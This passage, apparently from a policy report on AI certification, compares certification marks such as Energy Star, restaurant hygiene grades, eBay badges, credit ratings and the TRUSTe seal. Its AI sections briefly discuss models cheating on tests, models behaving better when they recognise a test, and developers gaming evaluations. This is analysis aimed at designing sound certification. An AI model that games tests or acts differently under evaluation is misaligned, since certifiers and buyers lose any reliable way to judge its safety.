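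A certifier that approves 15 of 20 fictitious products is about as lenient as the one in the first section that passes 80% of bad models. But this doesn't mean most labelled products on sale were bad. Real manufacturers had reputations to protect, and competitors sometimes tested their products and reported them. Complaints from competitors led to a 2008 agreement between the Department of Energy and LG about how to test certain refrigerators, and the department later ordered LG to remove the label from some of them. The GAO did not examine such checks on products already in shops. Government inspectors had earlier found these checks inadequate, and EPA officials admitted that they tested only high-volume products after certification.

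According to Waters (2010) in *Energy Star program is under fire*, Senator Susan Collins, who had requested the investigation, prepared proposals to change the programme. The agencies had already announced that outside laboratories would test most kinds of product before certification. Wendt, in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement*, describes an overhaul that also covered standards and enforcement. Manufacturers objected to the burden of the new process. Houde (2022) found that some manufacturers had to use an outside certifier, while others could still send in a list.

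It is harder to say how many labelled products have failed to meet the threshold since then. Neither of Houde's main studies measures this, and the price premiums he found can't be used to infer it, because buyers who trust the label will pay more for a labelled product whether or not it meets the threshold. The best evidence would be regular tests of certified models bought at random from shops. A count of withdrawn labels would be a poor substitute, since a rise could mean either worse products or better inspection.

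### Attempts to end the programme

The label is voluntary for manufacturers, but according to Fortune, Congress directed the EPA and the Department of Energy to run the programme. The second Trump administration considered eliminating it, and EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin told Congress in 2025 that his agency might privatise it instead. The programme was still fully active in November 2025, despite a proposed budget cut and a government shutdown, according to GlobeSt (2025).

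Congress then provided $33 million, although staff cuts had slowed the certification of new products (Contracting Business' *Department of Energy Takes Control of Energy Star Efficiency Program* (2026)). On 3 March 2026 the EPA agreed to let the Department of Energy lead the program, and the two agencies released a transition plan on 28 August. The transfer is due to be completed in July 2027, according to the EPA's *ENERGY STAR* page.

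Sarah Gleeson of the climate group Project Drawdown told Fortune that without Energy Star, consumers would find it harder to get trustworthy information about energy use. Houde's simulation suggests that refrigerator buyers would lose little information as long as the yellow label remained. The larger loss might be the pressure on manufacturers to make better models.

Loosening the legal minimum standards could also weaken the label without abolishing it. In June 2026 the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) announced a proposed rule to end appliance mandates that, in the department's view, raise costs and limit choice. Suppose a refrigerator may legally use 500 kWh a year, and the label requires 20% less, or 400. If the legal maximum rose to 625 kWh and officials kept the 20% rule, the label's threshold would rise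 to 500, and a model that had only just been legal would earn the label. More products would qualify without any of them improving. Officials could prevent this by fixing the threshold in kilowatt-hours.

Another proposal, from Trump's first term, was to fund the programme with a fee on manufacturers. Houde estimated that buyers would pay almost all of the fee through higher prices, with little effect on profits.

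### What is different about AI

A refrigerator's electricity use is a single, fairly stable number. Houde chose to study refrigerators partly because owners' habits barely affect that number, so a laboratory result is a good guide to how much electricity a refrigerator will use at home. An AI model's safety depends much more on what customers ask it to do and which tools and data they connect it to.

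AI safety also has many dimensions. If a certifier averaged a model's scores for different hazards, resistance to prompt injection could make up for frequent cheating. The certifier could instead require a pass on every hazard, but then the risk of wrongly failing a good model would grow with each test. A good model with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests has only a 77% chance (0.95^5) of passing them all, so the certifier would reject nearly a quarter of such models. Five separate marks would avoid both problems but give buyers more to read, and Energy Star appeals to buyers because they can understand it at a glance.

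A refrigerator built only to meet the threshold still saves its owner electricity, but an AI model trained to pass a particular test may score better without being safer. Appliance tests have had a milder form of this problem. The GAO cites findings by Consumer Reports and government inspectors that manufacturers could use computer controls to manipulate the measured energy use, much as an AI model might behave better when it recognises a test.

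AI buyers also have no equivalent of the figure on the yellow label, which every seller must show whether or not its product earns the mark. Publishing each model's test scores beside the mark would help buyers who want more detail and reward developers for exceeding the threshold. Houde suggests letter grades as another way to inform buyers. But he cites a Swiss study of cars graded from A to G in which only an A raised the price, so buyers may treat a whole scale as pass or fail.

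The reward for passing could also be larger for AI. NTIA suggested that certified developers might get some protection from lawsuits if Congress legislated for it. That protection could be worth far more than a few per cent on the price of a refrigerator, and a developer would get all of it just by reaching the threshold.

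## Restaurant grades and eBay badges: how marks inflate and what a higher bar does

Restaurant hygiene scores leave more room for grade inflation than refrigerator energy ratings, because they depend on what an inspector decides to write down rather than on a laboratory's meter reading. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) traces the history of restaurant grades in US cities. The federal Public Health Service proposed them in 1940, borrowing the idea from milk grading, and a restaurant then had to meet all 17 requirements to earn an A. By one estimate, about 400 cities had grading systems in 1951. The federal government dropped grades from its model food code in 1976, but some places kept them, and Los Angeles County started its own in 1998.

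### What the Los Angeles cards changed

In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to put inspection results in restaurant windows, and from 16 January 1998 inspectors issued a grade card after each visit. A restaurant starts with 100 points and loses points for each fault, such as five for food at the wrong temperature and three for signs of cockroaches. A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. The card shows the numerical score if it is below 70.

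Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used this sudden change to find out what the cards did. The county had inspected restaurants for years without showing customers the results. Inspectors arrived at random times, so some restaurants got their cards months before others, and each city in the county decided whether to make display compulsory. Jin and Leslie matched the inspections from 1996 to 1998 with tax records of quarterly sales, which left them with 13,544 restaurants.

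Before restaurants displayed grade cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene score had no detectable effect on its sales. Where display was compulsory, sales then rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. Sales rose by 0.7% at restaurants with a B and fell by 1% at those with a C. Customers apparently learned from the cards about hygiene they could not see for themselves, and chose restaurants accordingly.

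Hygiene scores also went up, from an average of about 75 in 1996 to about 90 at the end of 1998. Jin and Leslie attributed less than a third of that rise to the cards:

| Change | Date | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors stop giving a subjective overall rating | July 1997 | +8.1 points |
| Compulsory grade cards | From January 1998 | +4.4 points |
| Small revision of the list of faults | March 1998 | +2.3 points |

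They assumed that the July 1997 change did not make kitchens any cleaner. A certifier that revises its test can therefore raise every score without anyone becoming more lenient, so buyers comparing marks from different years need to know about the revision.

The 4.4 points might reflect cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. To find out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for illnesses usually caught from food. These fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County in 1998 and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. They also compared these admissions with those for other digestive disorders, which should not depend on restaurant hygiene, and concluded that compulsory cards had cut food-related admissions by about 20%. Some of this fall could have come from customers switching to cleaner restaurants, but the sales data suggested that not all of it did.

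### Why the health effect disappeared

Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world adopted restaurant grades after the study came out. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials and commentators cited the 20% figure in 61% of the debates it identified. Ho and his colleagues had accepted the figure themselves and were using it to plan a trial of grades in the Seattle area. But they found that food-related admissions vary so much by chance that even a 20% drop would be hard to detect, so they went back to the Los Angeles evidence.

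The original hospital data covered 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended them to 1983–2009 and added laboratory-confirmed illnesses, which by law must be reported to the health authorities. These far outnumber hospital admissions. In the late 1990s Los Angeles County had about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella and 1,701 confirmed cases.

The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California just before the cards arrived. The main cause seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Cases peaked in 1994 and 1995 and then fell across the region, including in Orange County, which did not grade restaurants at all:

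| Confirmed salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the year Los Angeles County introduced the cards, the rate fell by 20% there and by 41% in Orange County. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with all of California, including the north, which had no outbreak to recover from. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced cards, they found an apparent effect of about the same size.

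The original calculation also had a flaw that made the error worse. The aim was to measure how much food-related admissions changed in Los Angeles compared with elsewhere, and then subtract the same comparison for other digestive disorders. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, and changes measured in logarithms (−0.19 is a fall of about 17%), the sum is:

(−0.19 − (−0.19)) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01

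That is practically zero. Jin and Leslie's formula let the two kinds of illness follow different trends in Los Angeles but assumed a single trend everywhere else. In the rest of Southern California, food-related admissions were falling while the others were rising, so the formula replaced both changes with a value in between, −0.05. The Los Angeles figures also shift slightly when the formula is fitted to the data:

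(−0.20 − (−0.05)) − (0.09 − (−0.05)) = −0.29

This would be a fall of about a quarter, in data that show no effect.

In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They agreed that the fall was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles cards might have improved health in neighbouring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, quote them as accepting that results from the corrected formula are "more trustworthy".

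Handan-Nader and Ho give good reasons to doubt that the benefits spread. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and admissions there had been falling since 1994. Inspectors also needed months to reach the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles County, yet the supposed effect appeared across the region within the first quarter of 1998.

The corrected formula still gives one result in the original study's favour, a significant reduction of about 18% when the rest of California is the comparison and the original list of illnesses is used. But that comparison includes the north, and the effect was no longer significant once Ho and colleagues added campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning. The randomised trial in the Seattle area found no evidence of a health benefit either. It was designed to have an 85% chance of detecting a 20% fall in illness, so it could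 have missed a smaller one.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and sales, and their work does not cast doubt on them. Customers probably responded to the cards, and scores probably rose. But the hospital data had been the main reason to believe that higher scores meant cleaner kitchens.

### How grades drift upwards

By the end of 1998, about 70% of restaurants in Los Angeles County scored above 90. Ho's study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions found that nearly every restaurant in San Diego, which has graded restaurants since 1947, had an A. The distribution of scores is more revealing than a high share of As, which does not prove inflation.

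Before the grade cards, restaurant scores in Los Angeles formed a smooth curve. Afterwards there was a spike at exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie thought it more plausible that inspectors overlooked a fault when a restaurant was a point or two short than that owners improved their kitchens just enough for an A. Some owners may have done so, much as refrigerator makers aimed for the Energy Star threshold, but an owner can't control the result of a surprise inspection as precisely as an engineer controls electricity use.

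The county tried to stop this in 2017 (Makofske 2025, *Making the Violation Fit the Punishment?*). Some faults cost either two or four points, depending on how serious the inspector judges them. Under the new rule, a restaurant with more than one four-point fault loses another three points. Suppose an inspector finds two serious faults and a minor one worth two points. The restaurant would previously have scored 90 and kept its A. Now it scores 87 and gets a B. If the inspector records one of the serious faults as a two-point fault, however, the restaurant scores 92 and keeps its A.

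Inspectors seem to have scored leniently to protect restaurants' grades. Where the new rule put a letter grade at stake, they became 46% more likely to choose the smaller deduction, relative to similar inspections where it did not. Makofske also found that the inspectors who changed their scoring most when a grade was at stake were generally stricter overall. Others ignored the grade but often chose the smaller deduction anyway. A certifier that dismissed every examiner whose scores clustered suspiciously at the threshold might therefore lose its better examiners.

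Familiarity may also push grades up. *Grade inflation in restaurant hygiene inspections* (Kovács, Lehman and Carroll, 2020) examined 336,208 inspections of 27,119 Los Angeles restaurants by 493 inspectors between 2000 and 2010, and linked inflated grades to inspectors who dealt repeatedly with the same restaurant. An inspector who knows the owner may find it harder to give a bad grade. A more innocent explanation is that owners learn what a particular inspector cares about and fix those things first. In both cases the score would overstate the kitchen's overall cleanliness, and a new inspector would probably find more faults. AI developers could get to know a regular examiner in the same way, which is a reason to rotate examiners as well as test questions.

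Owners have good reason to press for a better grade. In Jin and Leslie's data, the difference between an A and a B was worth about 5% of sales, or $13,000 a year for an average restaurant. After New York introduced letter grades in 2010, restaurateurs complained, and the city council held a six-hour hearing on the system in March 2012. In an informal council survey, two thirds of restaurateurs called the system poor, including most of those with an A. Ho found that settling disputes over grades took inspectors away from the restaurants that posed the greatest risk to health. Pressure from owners can therefore make a mark less useful even if no inspector gives in.

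An owner can also ask for another inspection. In the second half of 1998, Los Angeles County began to let each restaurant request one a year for $161, so that owners who quickly corrected a fault wouldn't have to display a low grade for months. If the owner has fixed the problem, the new grade is more accurate. But inspectors came only about twice a year, so moving from a B to an A could add about $6,500 in sales before the next visit, and an owner might reasonably pay $161 just for another chance at an A. Few owners requested a re-inspection in 1998, so it can't explain much of the early rise in scores. Ho reports that restaurants in San Diego and Los Angeles could later pay for a new inspection as soon as the next day, and that owners in New York could predict when the inspector would return.

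Repeated inspections inflate grades most when the scores are unreliable. New York's scores were unreliable because a restaurant's score in one year was a poor predictor of how clean it would be later. An owner who can ask for another visit needs to be lucky only once, as does a Chinese chatbot provider that draws new test questions after a failure. If a kitchen that deserves a B would get an A on 40% of visits, its chance of getting at least one A rises to 64% with two visits and 78% with three. An AI certifier could guard against this by counting all the attempts or publishing how many there were.

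Where owners can choose whether to display a grade, the best restaurants may not display one. Maricopa County in Arizona introduced voluntary grades in 2011, and Bederson, Jin and colleagues found in *Incomplete Disclosure* that only 58% of later inspections led to a grade online. Restaurants with poor results tended not to publish them. But among those that earned an A, the cleaner ones were less likely to publish it than the ones that had only just qualified, which Bederson and colleagues think was a way of showing that they did not need the grade. A customer who saw no grade therefore could not tell whether the kitchen was among the best in the county or among the worst.

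### A harder badge on eBay

Ho suggests moving the thresholds to counter inflation. The online marketplace eBay did this in September 2009, when it replaced its PowerSeller badge for good sellers with one that was harder to get, called Top Rated Seller. These badges come from a company rather than a government, but they serve the same purpose for buyers. In *Raising the Bar*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2023) studied the change by comparing hundreds of product categories, because the new rules removed many badges in some and few in others.

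A higher threshold can make buyers think better of sellers both with and without the badge, even if no seller improves. Imagine five sellers who complete 99%, 97%, 95%, 93% and 91% of their orders without trouble:

| Threshold | Average with badge | Average without badge |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 97% | 92% |
| 97% | 98% | 93% |

When the seller at 95% loses his badge, average reliability rises both among sellers with a badge and among those without, because he was the worst of the first group and is now the best of the second. Buyers who know only who has a badge should now be willing to pay a little more to every seller except him. They used to treat him as a 97% seller and now treat him as a 93% one, although he is as reliable as before.

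The eBay data fit this account. Sellers who kept a badge gained from the change, as did those who had never had one, while sellers who lost theirs did worse. More new sellers entered the categories where badges had become scarcer, including more very good and more very poor ones. A very good newcomer could expect a more valuable badge, and a poor one benefited because buyers now thought better of unbadged sellers. A middling newcomer probably couldn't qualify for the new badge.

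*Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification* (Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus, 2015) compared nearly identical listings on eBay's British site that differed in whether the seller had the Top Rated badge. The badge increased demand more in categories where few other sellers had one. It also helped more in crowded markets and for sellers with a short record.

A simple example shows why rarity might have this effect. Ten sellers offer the same product to 100 buyers, half of whom insist on a badge while the rest choose at random:

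| Sellers with a badge | Sales for each of them | Sales for each seller without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 5 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 |
| 9 | 10.6 | 5 |

A badge brings a seller 50 extra sales if he is the only one who has it, but fewer than six if nine sellers have one. A certifier that lets standards slip therefore makes its mark less valuable to honest holders, and the best of them may stop applying, as the cleanest restaurants in Maricopa County stopped applying for As.

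The finding about short records suggests that a government mark would help an unknown AI developer more than Google or OpenAI. This favours certification, since a mark could let a careful newcomer compete with famous names, but well-known developers would have less reason to apply.

### When every leading model passes

In Gray Swan's cheating tests, GPT-6.2 Astra had a cheating rate of 0.8%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. If a mark required a rate below 20%, the first three would earn it. The mark would not help a buyer choose between Astra and Hydrogen, although Hydrogen cheated 23 times as often. But a buyer who cannot run tests might still avoid Flash, the worst of the four, because it lacked the mark.

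With a threshold of 5%, only Astra would pass. That would help buyers who want the most honest model, but Neon would look no better than Flash, like the eBay seller who lost his badge without getting any worse. Two levels, at 5% and 20%, would separate all of these models except Neon and Hydrogen. Each extra level adds another cutoff where an examiner may be tempted to give a borderline model the better mark.

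If nearly all models pass, it may work better to mark the ones that fail. San Francisco tried this for restaurants with the review site Yelp, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. When Yelp began to show hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others. An alert shown only on the pages of the worst restaurants then reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that got an alert became less likely to get a second one. Customers who would never look up a hygiene score may well notice a warning. For AI, such a warning would require the government to test models whose developers had not volunteered them for testing.

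A certifier of AI could also check for inflation by keeping an exact copy of every model it examines. A health department can't do the same with restaurants. Nobody can inspect a kitchen as it was in 1998, so it is hard to be sure how much of the rise in scores was real. If the share of AI models that pass rose from 60% to 95% in three years, the certifier could give some of the old models to its current examiners without telling them which they were. It would know the standard had slipped if models that had failed before now passed.

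## Credit ratings before 2008: when buyers stopped checking

Diners can't inspect a restaurant's kitchen, so they lose little by relying on its grade. But the banks and funds that bought mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis could have paid analysts to examine the loans. The extent to which they did so is the best-documented evidence on complacency among professional buyers.

Buyers relied on credit ratings, which are agencies' opinions of how likely a borrower is to repay. The scale runs from AAA ("triple-A") through AA, A and BBB down to C or D. Bonds rated BBB or better are called "investment grade".

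### How a private grade became official

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), the two largest agencies, originally sold their ratings to investors. In 1936 US regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to recognise certain agencies and use their ratings to decide how much capital brokers had to hold. Other regulators later relied on the same list. A triple-A from a recognised agency had in effect become an approval mark, although no official checked the ratings themselves.

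A high rating also reduced the capital a bank had to hold against a security. From 2002, US banks could give triple-A and double-A mortgage securities the same low risk weight as the debt of government-sponsored lenders, according to *Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress* (Adelino, 2010). They needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of these securities, compared with $4 for ordinary home loans and $8 for BBB mortgage securities. Money-market funds could hold only highly rated debt. Banks and funds therefore had a reason to want a high rating even if they learned nothing from it.

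In the early 1970s, the agencies started charging bond issuers instead of investors. An issuer could choose its agency, and the agencies gave the banks arranging deals free access to their software, so a bank could tell roughly what grade to expect. If the bank and the agency could not agree, the bank could pay a small fee to end the contract and try another agency. The three main agencies' revenues doubled between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion a year, mostly from rating complex securities, according to figures published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

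Investors did not push hard for strict grades either. Moody's observed in a 2007 memo that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades of what they already own (quoted in Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens*).

### How far the grades were inflated

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds whose income goes to several classes of investor in a fixed order. The senior class gets paid first and the junior classes absorb the first losses, so the senior class can be much safer than the average loan in the pool. The senior class's rating depends on its size. If it makes up 40% of the pool, it loses money only when losses exceed 60% of the pool, but if it makes up 70%, losses above 30% are enough.

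Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used one major agency's data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each CDO that qualified for triple-A under the agency's own model with the share the agency actually rated triple-A. The actual share was 12.1 percentage points larger on average, and it was larger in 84% of the cases where the two differed. In the fifth of CDOs where the smallest share qualified, 42.6% did, and the agency added another 26.8 points. It added almost nothing in the fifth where the largest share qualified. As a result, investors saw triple-A classes of similar size backed by very different pools.

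Griffin and Tang found that insurance, extra collateral and experienced managers, which might have justified departing from the model, did not explain the additions. CDOs with larger additions were later downgraded more severely, which is hard to reconcile with sound judgement. The agency had also departed from its published standards. More than 90% of the triple-A classes issued before April 2007 met only its double-A standard for default risk. Griffin and Tang estimated that the average triple-A class would have been rated BBB if the agency had followed both its model and its standards.

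Competition may have made ratings more generous. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch, in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose, became less closely related to the yields investors demanded, and predicted default less well, plausibly because an issuer with three agencies to choose from can more easily find a lenient one. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, re-examined corporate bonds and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence from CDOs is stronger, because researchers could compare an agency's ratings with its own calculations.

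Moody's gave its triple-A rating to 42,625 residential mortgage securities between 2000 and 2007, including 9,029 in 2006 alone, or more than 30 every working day. It later downgraded 83% of the $869 billion of mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* reports these figures from a 2010 statement by Phil Angelides, chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

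That percentage does not by itself show how inflated the ratings were, because even a careful agency would have had to downgrade many securities when house prices collapsed. It does not measure losses either, since many investors in downgraded triple-A securities eventually got most of their money back.

The ratings also contained information. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) found that deals backed by riskier mortgages had smaller shares of highly rated securities. In Adelino's data, the agencies had downgraded 16% of triple-A mortgage securities by September 2008, and downgraded 42% of double-A securities in the first nine months of that year. The mark was therefore informative in Edelman's sense, because better securities got it more often. An investor could reasonably have used ratings to rank securities, but not to conclude that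 a triple-A security was almost free of risk.

### Did investors do their own analysis?

Adelino's test uses a security's yield when it is first sold. Suppose two double-A securities go on sale in the same month, and one pays half a percentage point more than US government debt while the other pays one and a half points more. If investors relied only on the rating, the gap must reflect something other than credit risk, such as how soon homeowners might repay their loans, and the two securities should be equally likely to get into trouble. If investors had studied the mortgages, the security with the higher yield should be more likely to get into trouble.

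He applied this idea to 67,412 mortgage securities issued between 2003 and 2007, about 80% of the US market:

1. He calculated how much more each security paid at issue than government debt of similar maturity.
2. He recorded whether the agencies had downgraded it by the end of 2007 and by September 2008, and whether its rating had fallen to CC or lower, which he counted as a default. He had no data on actual losses.
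3. He compared securities with the same original rating, after allowing for when they were issued, how long they would run and what type they were.
4. He asked whether those with higher yields had done worse.

The table shows what happens to the risk when the yield rises by about one percentage point, from the 25th percentile to the 75th:

| Original rating | Probability of a downgrade | Probability of default |
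|---|---|---|
| All ratings together | 12–18% higher | 23–33% higher |
| AA to BB | 5–10% higher | 15–60% higher |
| Triple-A | No significant change | No significant change, but very few cases |

These are relative increases, so a 10% rise would take a 30% risk to 33%. Below triple-A, investors had information that the ratings did not reflect, and they sometimes judged risk better than the agencies did. Adelino compared A-rated securities with high yields to BBB-rated securities with low yields, where investors and agencies disagreed about which were riskier. The agencies downgraded the A-rated group more often, by 11 percentage points, or by 4 points after he allowed for other features.

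Investors in triple-A securities showed no such knowledge. Adelino looked only at the lowest-priority triple-A class in each pool, which investors had most reason to examine because it would take losses before the other triple-A classes. The results were broadly the same when he tested fixed-rate and floating-rate securities separately, and when he used a method designed to correct for errors in measuring yields, which could have hidden a real relationship. There were two exceptions: triple-A yields did predict downgrades for fixed-rate securities in the last quarter he studied and for the largest 25% of issues. Studying the loans costs about the same for a large issue as for a small one, so investors gain more from it when there is more to buy.

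Triple-A classes made up about 90% of the value of the rated securities in his data, so investors as a group seem to have done useful analysis of their own on roughly a tenth of the market and relied on the rating for most of the rest.

Skipping the analysis may have looked sensible to triple-A investors at the time. Suppose half of all deals are bad, and good and bad deals sell at the same price. For every $100 invested, a bad deal is expected to lose $10 more than a good one in the junior class, but only 40 cents more in the triple-A class. Analysis that identifies the bad deals is therefore worth $5 per $100 to a junior investor and 20 cents to a triple-A investor. If it costs $1 per $100, only the junior investor should pay for it. But if the agency has inflated the grade and the true difference in the triple-A class is $4, the analysis is worth $2 to the triple-A investor, who should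 pay for it too. Triple-A investors can't discover this without doing some of the analysis they skipped because of the rating.

### Misplaced trust or a convenient rule?

Investors may instead have known the ratings were weak and bought the securities because a triple-A rating satisfied their regulators. In that case nobody was deceived, and better information would not have changed much. The Commission found signs of both explanations. It concluded that investors relied on the agencies "often blindly", but also that some had to use ratings, and that financial institutions traded securities they had never examined or knew to be defective.

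Yields help to separate the two explanations. Every triple-A mortgage security gave a bank the same capital treatment, so a bank that knew which ones were weak would still have wanted a higher yield on them. Adelino found little sign that investors demanded one. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) found that mortgage securities in more complex deals defaulted more but did not pay investors higher yields. Among triple-A securities, a one-standard-deviation increase in complexity was associated with 17% more defaults.

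The capital rules also do not explain why yields failed to predict downgrades only for triple-A securities. US banks could hold double-A mortgage securities on the same terms, yet double-A yields did predict downgrades. This evidence is not decisive, because newer international rules treated the two grades differently and some funds bought only triple-A.

There is some evidence that investors did not rely on ratings alone. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* found that during the boom, investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from large issuers than on those from small ones, even when the securities were rated triple-A. The large issuers' securities later fell further in price. Some investors evidently suspected that important clients could get more lenient ratings. Investors might also have distrusted all triple-A mortgage securities equally. Adelino's test could not detect this,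 because it would have raised yields on all of them without helping to predict which would fail.

Executives' later statements are less useful as evidence. Citigroup's chief executive told the Commission that he would not have found it remarkable for the bank to own $40 billion of highly rated mortgage securities. This suggests he trusted the ratings, but an executive under investigation has good reason to want to look trusting rather than reckless.

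Rule changes and news about ratings can help show why investors bought triple-A securities, especially when they come at different times. If investors bought them only to satisfy regulators, demand should fall when a regulator stops counting ratings, even if nobody has learned anything new about the loans. If they trusted the agencies, demand should fall when they learn of the agencies' mistakes, even if the rules stay the same. The events of 2007 and 2008 look more like the second case. According to the Senate investigation *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, mass downgrades shocked the market and helped cause its collapse, although a new triple-A security would still have satisfied the capital rules. Bad news about mortgages arrived at the same time, which makes the effect of the downgrades hard to isolate, but misplaced trust seems to explain more of the demand for triple-A securities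 than knowing use of a loophole. The rules probably made the problem worse by giving investors a reason not to check the loans themselves.

### Taking ratings out of the rules

Congress tried to remove that reason in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 939A required every federal agency to replace credit ratings in its regulations with another standard of creditworthiness. From 2013, a national bank that wanted to treat a bond as investment grade had to judge for itself whether the issuer could meet its commitments. It could consult a rating but not rely on it alone. For mortgage securities, the capital rules replaced ratings with a formula based on facts such as how many of the loans were behind on payments and how much of the pool would absorb losses before the security did. In 2015, the SEC removed ratings from its rule on what money-market funds may hold.

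Under the Act, issuers still paid the rating agencies, as Banker & Tradesman noted when the Senate investigation ended in 2011. The investigators wanted the SEC to rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings, which would have given buyers something like an error rate for each agency.

Some official decisions still relied on ratings. When the Federal Reserve bought corporate bonds in 2020 to support the economy during the pandemic, it generally required the issuer to have had an investment-grade rating just before the programme began. It needed a rule it could apply to hundreds of companies in a few weeks, and it had no better one ready. The Act did not cover the state regulators who oversee insurance companies, and ratings still determine the regulatory treatment of most bonds that insurers hold. Many private funds also have limits based on ratings in their contracts with investors.

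*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examined ratings of governments between 2000 and 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but stronger regulatory pressure on the agencies weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. This is mildly encouraging about the supervision of rating agencies. It does not show that removing ratings from the rules made investors more careful. That is harder to establish because the removal came after a crisis that had already frightened investors.

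Removing a mark from the rules also has a drawback. A small bank with two people in its investment department can't analyse thousands of mortgages, so if regulators tell it to use its own judgement, it may just copy the rating report into its own paperwork.

### If banks and agencies may buy only approved AI models

A regulator could require banks to use only AI models that carry an approval mark, and a government could require the same of its departments. Dubai already plans to require its Seal for government projects. Such a rule would strengthen the protection from blame that Tillipman described, and the person choosing a model could value that protection far more than what the mark tells them about the model.

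Imagine an official choosing between two models. One has the original mark from the first section and a 12.5% chance of being bad. The other has no mark, but thorough tests in his own department have put its chance of being bad at 5%. If the marked model fails, he gets a reprimand, which he would pay $1,000 to avoid. If the unmarked one fails, he loses a promotion worth $50,000:

| Model | Chance it is bad | Cost to the official if it is | Expected cost to him |
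|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 12.5% | $1,000 | $125 |
| Unmarked, tested | 5% | $50,000 | $2,500 |

The official will choose the marked model, although it is two and a half times as likely to be bad. He would do the same if the certifier passed every model it reviewed, because his expected cost would rise only to $300. Both of Edelman's explanations for why a worthless mark may survive require buyers to be mistaken about it. But an official protected by the rules can know that the mark is worthless and still insist on it.

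He also has less reason to test the marked model himself. If he finds a fault, he must either start again with another supplier or go ahead with a record that he knew about it. If he doesn't look, he can truthfully say that he relied on the government's approval. A clearer label or a list of known weaknesses would not fix this kind of complacency, because the official already understands what the mark means.

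A rule could instead protect buyers only if they had also tested the model on their own work and kept the results. National banks have had a similar duty for bonds since 2013. Some buyers would do the minimum, so a supervisor would need to read a sample of the test records. Hospitals and local councils too small to run their own tests could share them. Alternatively, regulators could write measured results into the rule, as US regulators did when they replaced ratings with facts about the loans. A bank might have to choose a model whose cheating rate was below 2% for one task and below 10% for another. But a developer can game a test more easily than an issuer can change how many borrowers have stopped paying.

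A mark is also harder to withdraw when rules depend on it. On one day in January 2008, according to the Senate investigation, S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. Downgrades set off sales of securities that lost their investment-grade status. If 500 hospitals could use only approved models and half relied on the same one, withdrawing its mark over a serious fault would force 250 hospitals to switch it off. The certifier might well hesitate, leaving the mark on a model that no longer deserved it. A rule that gave users a fixed period to change models, with extra human checks in the meantime, would make it easier for the certifier to act promptly.

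## Seals and audits paid for by the firm examined

Like rating agencies, the privacy certifier TRUSTe depended on fees from the firms it examined. A website that wanted TRUSTe's seal applied for it, paid up to $7,999 a year, and could then show the logo where customers registered or paid. Microsoft and eBay displayed it. In 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, endorsed such private seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

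### Were the certified sites safer?

To find out whether sites deserved the seal, Edelman used data on things that visitors could not see. The data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software visited websites automatically. It typed a different email address into each form it found and counted the messages each address received. It also downloaded the programs on offer, installed each on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman then looked up which of more than 500,000 popular sites had a seal from TRUSTe or its rival BBBOnLine.

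| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

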